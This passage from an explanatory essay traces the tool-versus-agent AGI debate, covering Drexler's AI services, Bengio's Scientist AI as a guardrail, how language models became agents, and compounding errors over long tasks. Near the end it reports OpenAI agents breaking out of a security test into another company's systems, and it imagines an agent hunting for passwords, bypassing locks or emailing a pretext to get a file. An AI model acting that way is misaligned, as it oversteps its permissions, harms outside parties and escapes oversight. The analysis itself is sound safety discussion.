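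Google Maps is an imperfect example of a tool. It sends drivers down certain roads, their phones report the new traffic, and it changes its recommendations. Gwern calls it a "secret agent" because it affects the world through its users and Google has a reason to get them to use it more. Any driver can refuse a route, but that has little effect on traffic if most drivers follow theirs.

### Many services instead of one agent

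Drexler thought both sides were wrong to picture AGI as a single machine. He expected companies to keep developing separate AI services, such as translation, engineering design and medical diagnosis, until the services together could do everything. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) compares this to how we replaced human muscles. The same body can run, lift and fight, but we built cars, cranes and guns as separate machines.

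Translation was one of Drexler's main examples. A translator may need to know a great deal, but its task ends when it has produced the translation, so a system can have very broad knowledge without broad goals. Similarly, several services could work on curing cancer without anyone giving that goal to a single agent. One service could propose molecules, another could predict their side effects, and a third could check the work of the first two for mistakes. Doctors, patients and regulators would decide which drugs to test.

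The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already objected to this sort of plan in 2014. He argued that the economy contains too many tasks for anyone to write special software for all of them, and that some would change before the work was finished. Drexler answered by including a service that develops new services. Someone who needed a program to identify diseases in olive trees could ask for one, and AI systems would help to design, train and test it. Drexler wrote that "comprehensive" in his proposal meant much the same as "general" in AGI. On this view, strong AI could be a collection of narrow tools, with general intelligence belonging to the collection rather than to any one tool.

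But something has to connect the services, and a program that could work out what people want, divide the job, choose the services and check the results would need considerable general intelligence. If it also carried out the plan, it would be hard to distinguish from a general agent. Drexler admitted that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and expected someone to build unsafe agents unless others prevented it. He hoped that people would by then have powerful services to help them deal with such agents. Dividing the work would also let people test each part and have rival systems criticise one another's plans.

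Alexander also suggested that some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and so may require the common sense that people get from knowing a little about thousands of subjects. Drexler replied that a system with such common sense could still be a service. Alexander wondered, too, whether agents might be easier to train, and whether good thinking might depend on choosing what to investigate next, as agents do.

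Drexler was wrong about the separate machines, at least for work with language. The same model can translate a letter, write a program and explain a diagnosis. In 2023 he acknowledged that language models had weakened his case, because they combined many abilities in one system and might make general agents easier to build. Companies can still divide the work as he proposed, for example by having one copy of a model write a program and another review it, but this is a weaker safeguard if both copies tend to overlook the same mistakes.

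### A scientist without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would try to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Today's language models imitate what people write, including their lies and excuses. Scientist AI would instead treat "someone wrote that the bridge is safe" as an observation to explain, and separately estimate whether the bridge was safe.

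It would also keep several theories in mind instead of relying on the likeliest. To estimate the chance of harm from an action, it would calculate

chance of harm = the sum, over every theory, of (probability of the theory, given the data) × (chance of harm if the theory is true)

Suppose an AI agent wants to delete some old files. There is a 90% chance that they are duplicates, in which case deleting them has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. There is a 10% chance that they are a hospital's only backups, in which case the chance of harm is 50%. The total chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5%. A company that allowed a risk of up to 1% would block the deletion, although a system that considered only the more likely possibility would have approved it.

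Tallinn's objection applies here too. Someone could repeatedly ask Scientist AI which action would make them the most money, and have a simple program carry out the answers. The combined system would have a goal even though the predictor had none. Bengio and colleagues can reply that their system is useful even in a world full of agents, because it could act as a guardrail that checks what the agents propose to do. People would still have to install the guardrail and keep it when it slowed them down. The paper is also a research plan, so it can't show that such a predictor would be as capable as the agents it was meant to check.

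### How an answering system becomes an agent

Neither side in the original debate foresaw that AI would become good at conversation before it could act well on its own. Yudkowsky had argued that a powerful AI would need goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky expected programmers to work out how humans make predictions and program that method into a computer. Instead, developers trained networks to predict text without fully understanding what the networks had learned. By 2023 the resulting models could discuss almost anything but were poor at carrying out a task without help.

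That April, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) asked forum readers which side had been right. One reader thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because the models were more general than the tool side had expected and much less like agents than the agent side had expected. Another still expected agents, and promised to admit being very wrong if the best systems were "basically autocomplete" five years later.

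Developers needed only a few additions to turn these models into agents:

1. Tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a web search or a command to run a program. Ordinary software recognises the request and carries it out.
2. A loop. The software adds the result to the text in front of the model and runs the model again. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit.
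3. Memory. A model can take in only so much text at once, so it writes notes to a file and reads them later.
4. Training on tasks. The model attempts many tasks, and a program or another model checks the results. A training procedure then adjusts the network to make the successful sequences of steps more likely.

Suppose a florist needs a van on Saturday. A chatbot might list some hire companies and suggest questions to ask. An agent could search the companies' websites, find that the cheapest is closed at weekends, try the next one, fill in the booking form and pay.

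The loop is very similar to Tallinn's master program. The main difference is that Tallinn's program had a fixed goal, while today's agents usually receive a request in ordinary language and have to work out what the user wants. A conversational search system already has a simple loop, since it can read its results and search again, but it is a very limited agent because searching hardly changes anything outside the system. If the developers also let it send emails, spend money or delete files, it can do far more with the same network.

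The first three additions came quickly. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking an action. Given one or two worked examples to imitate, the model did much better than systems trained for a text-based household game and a simulated online shop. The following March, a program called Auto-GPT let anyone give GPT-4 a goal and leave it running, though it often repeated itself or lost track of what it was doing.

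One reason is that small errors add up over a task with many steps, as they do over the digits of a long sum:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 100 right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A model that is right 95% of the time can be a very useful chatbot but a hopeless agent, because the chance of a mistake grows with each step of a task. Agents that notice and correct their mistakes do better than this suggests, and training on tasks can teach them to do so. Because errors accumulate, modest improvements in a model's answers can greatly increase the length of the tasks it can do. The research group METR estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks that leading models could finish half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It measured length by how long the tasks took skilled people, and the best models had reached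 about an hour.

By late 2026, the same models that answered questions also carried out long tasks, often including programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Karnofsky was right that a very broad system could start as something close to a tool, but the prediction that people would leave it that way was wrong. The companies that built the models turned them into agents, and many customers were glad to pay for them.

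A predictor of text may also behave like an agent because people's writing is full of plans. A model has to work out what a burglar would do next to continue a story about one convincingly. If the model's output is connected to tools, the burglar's next step may become a real command. Gwern thought the idea that a tool might contain something like an agent was mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved so good at playing such roles.

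Acting changes the risks, but it doesn't by itself distinguish strong AI from narrow tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents showed how the risks change when they broke out of a security test and into another company's systems. Knight Capital's trading software also acted, but it could lose a fortune only by buying and selling shares. A broad agent that can't open a file may search for a password, write a program to get around the lock, or email someone a plausible reason to send a copy. Its builders can't easily list everything it might try, because it can draw on most of what people have written about getting past obstacles.
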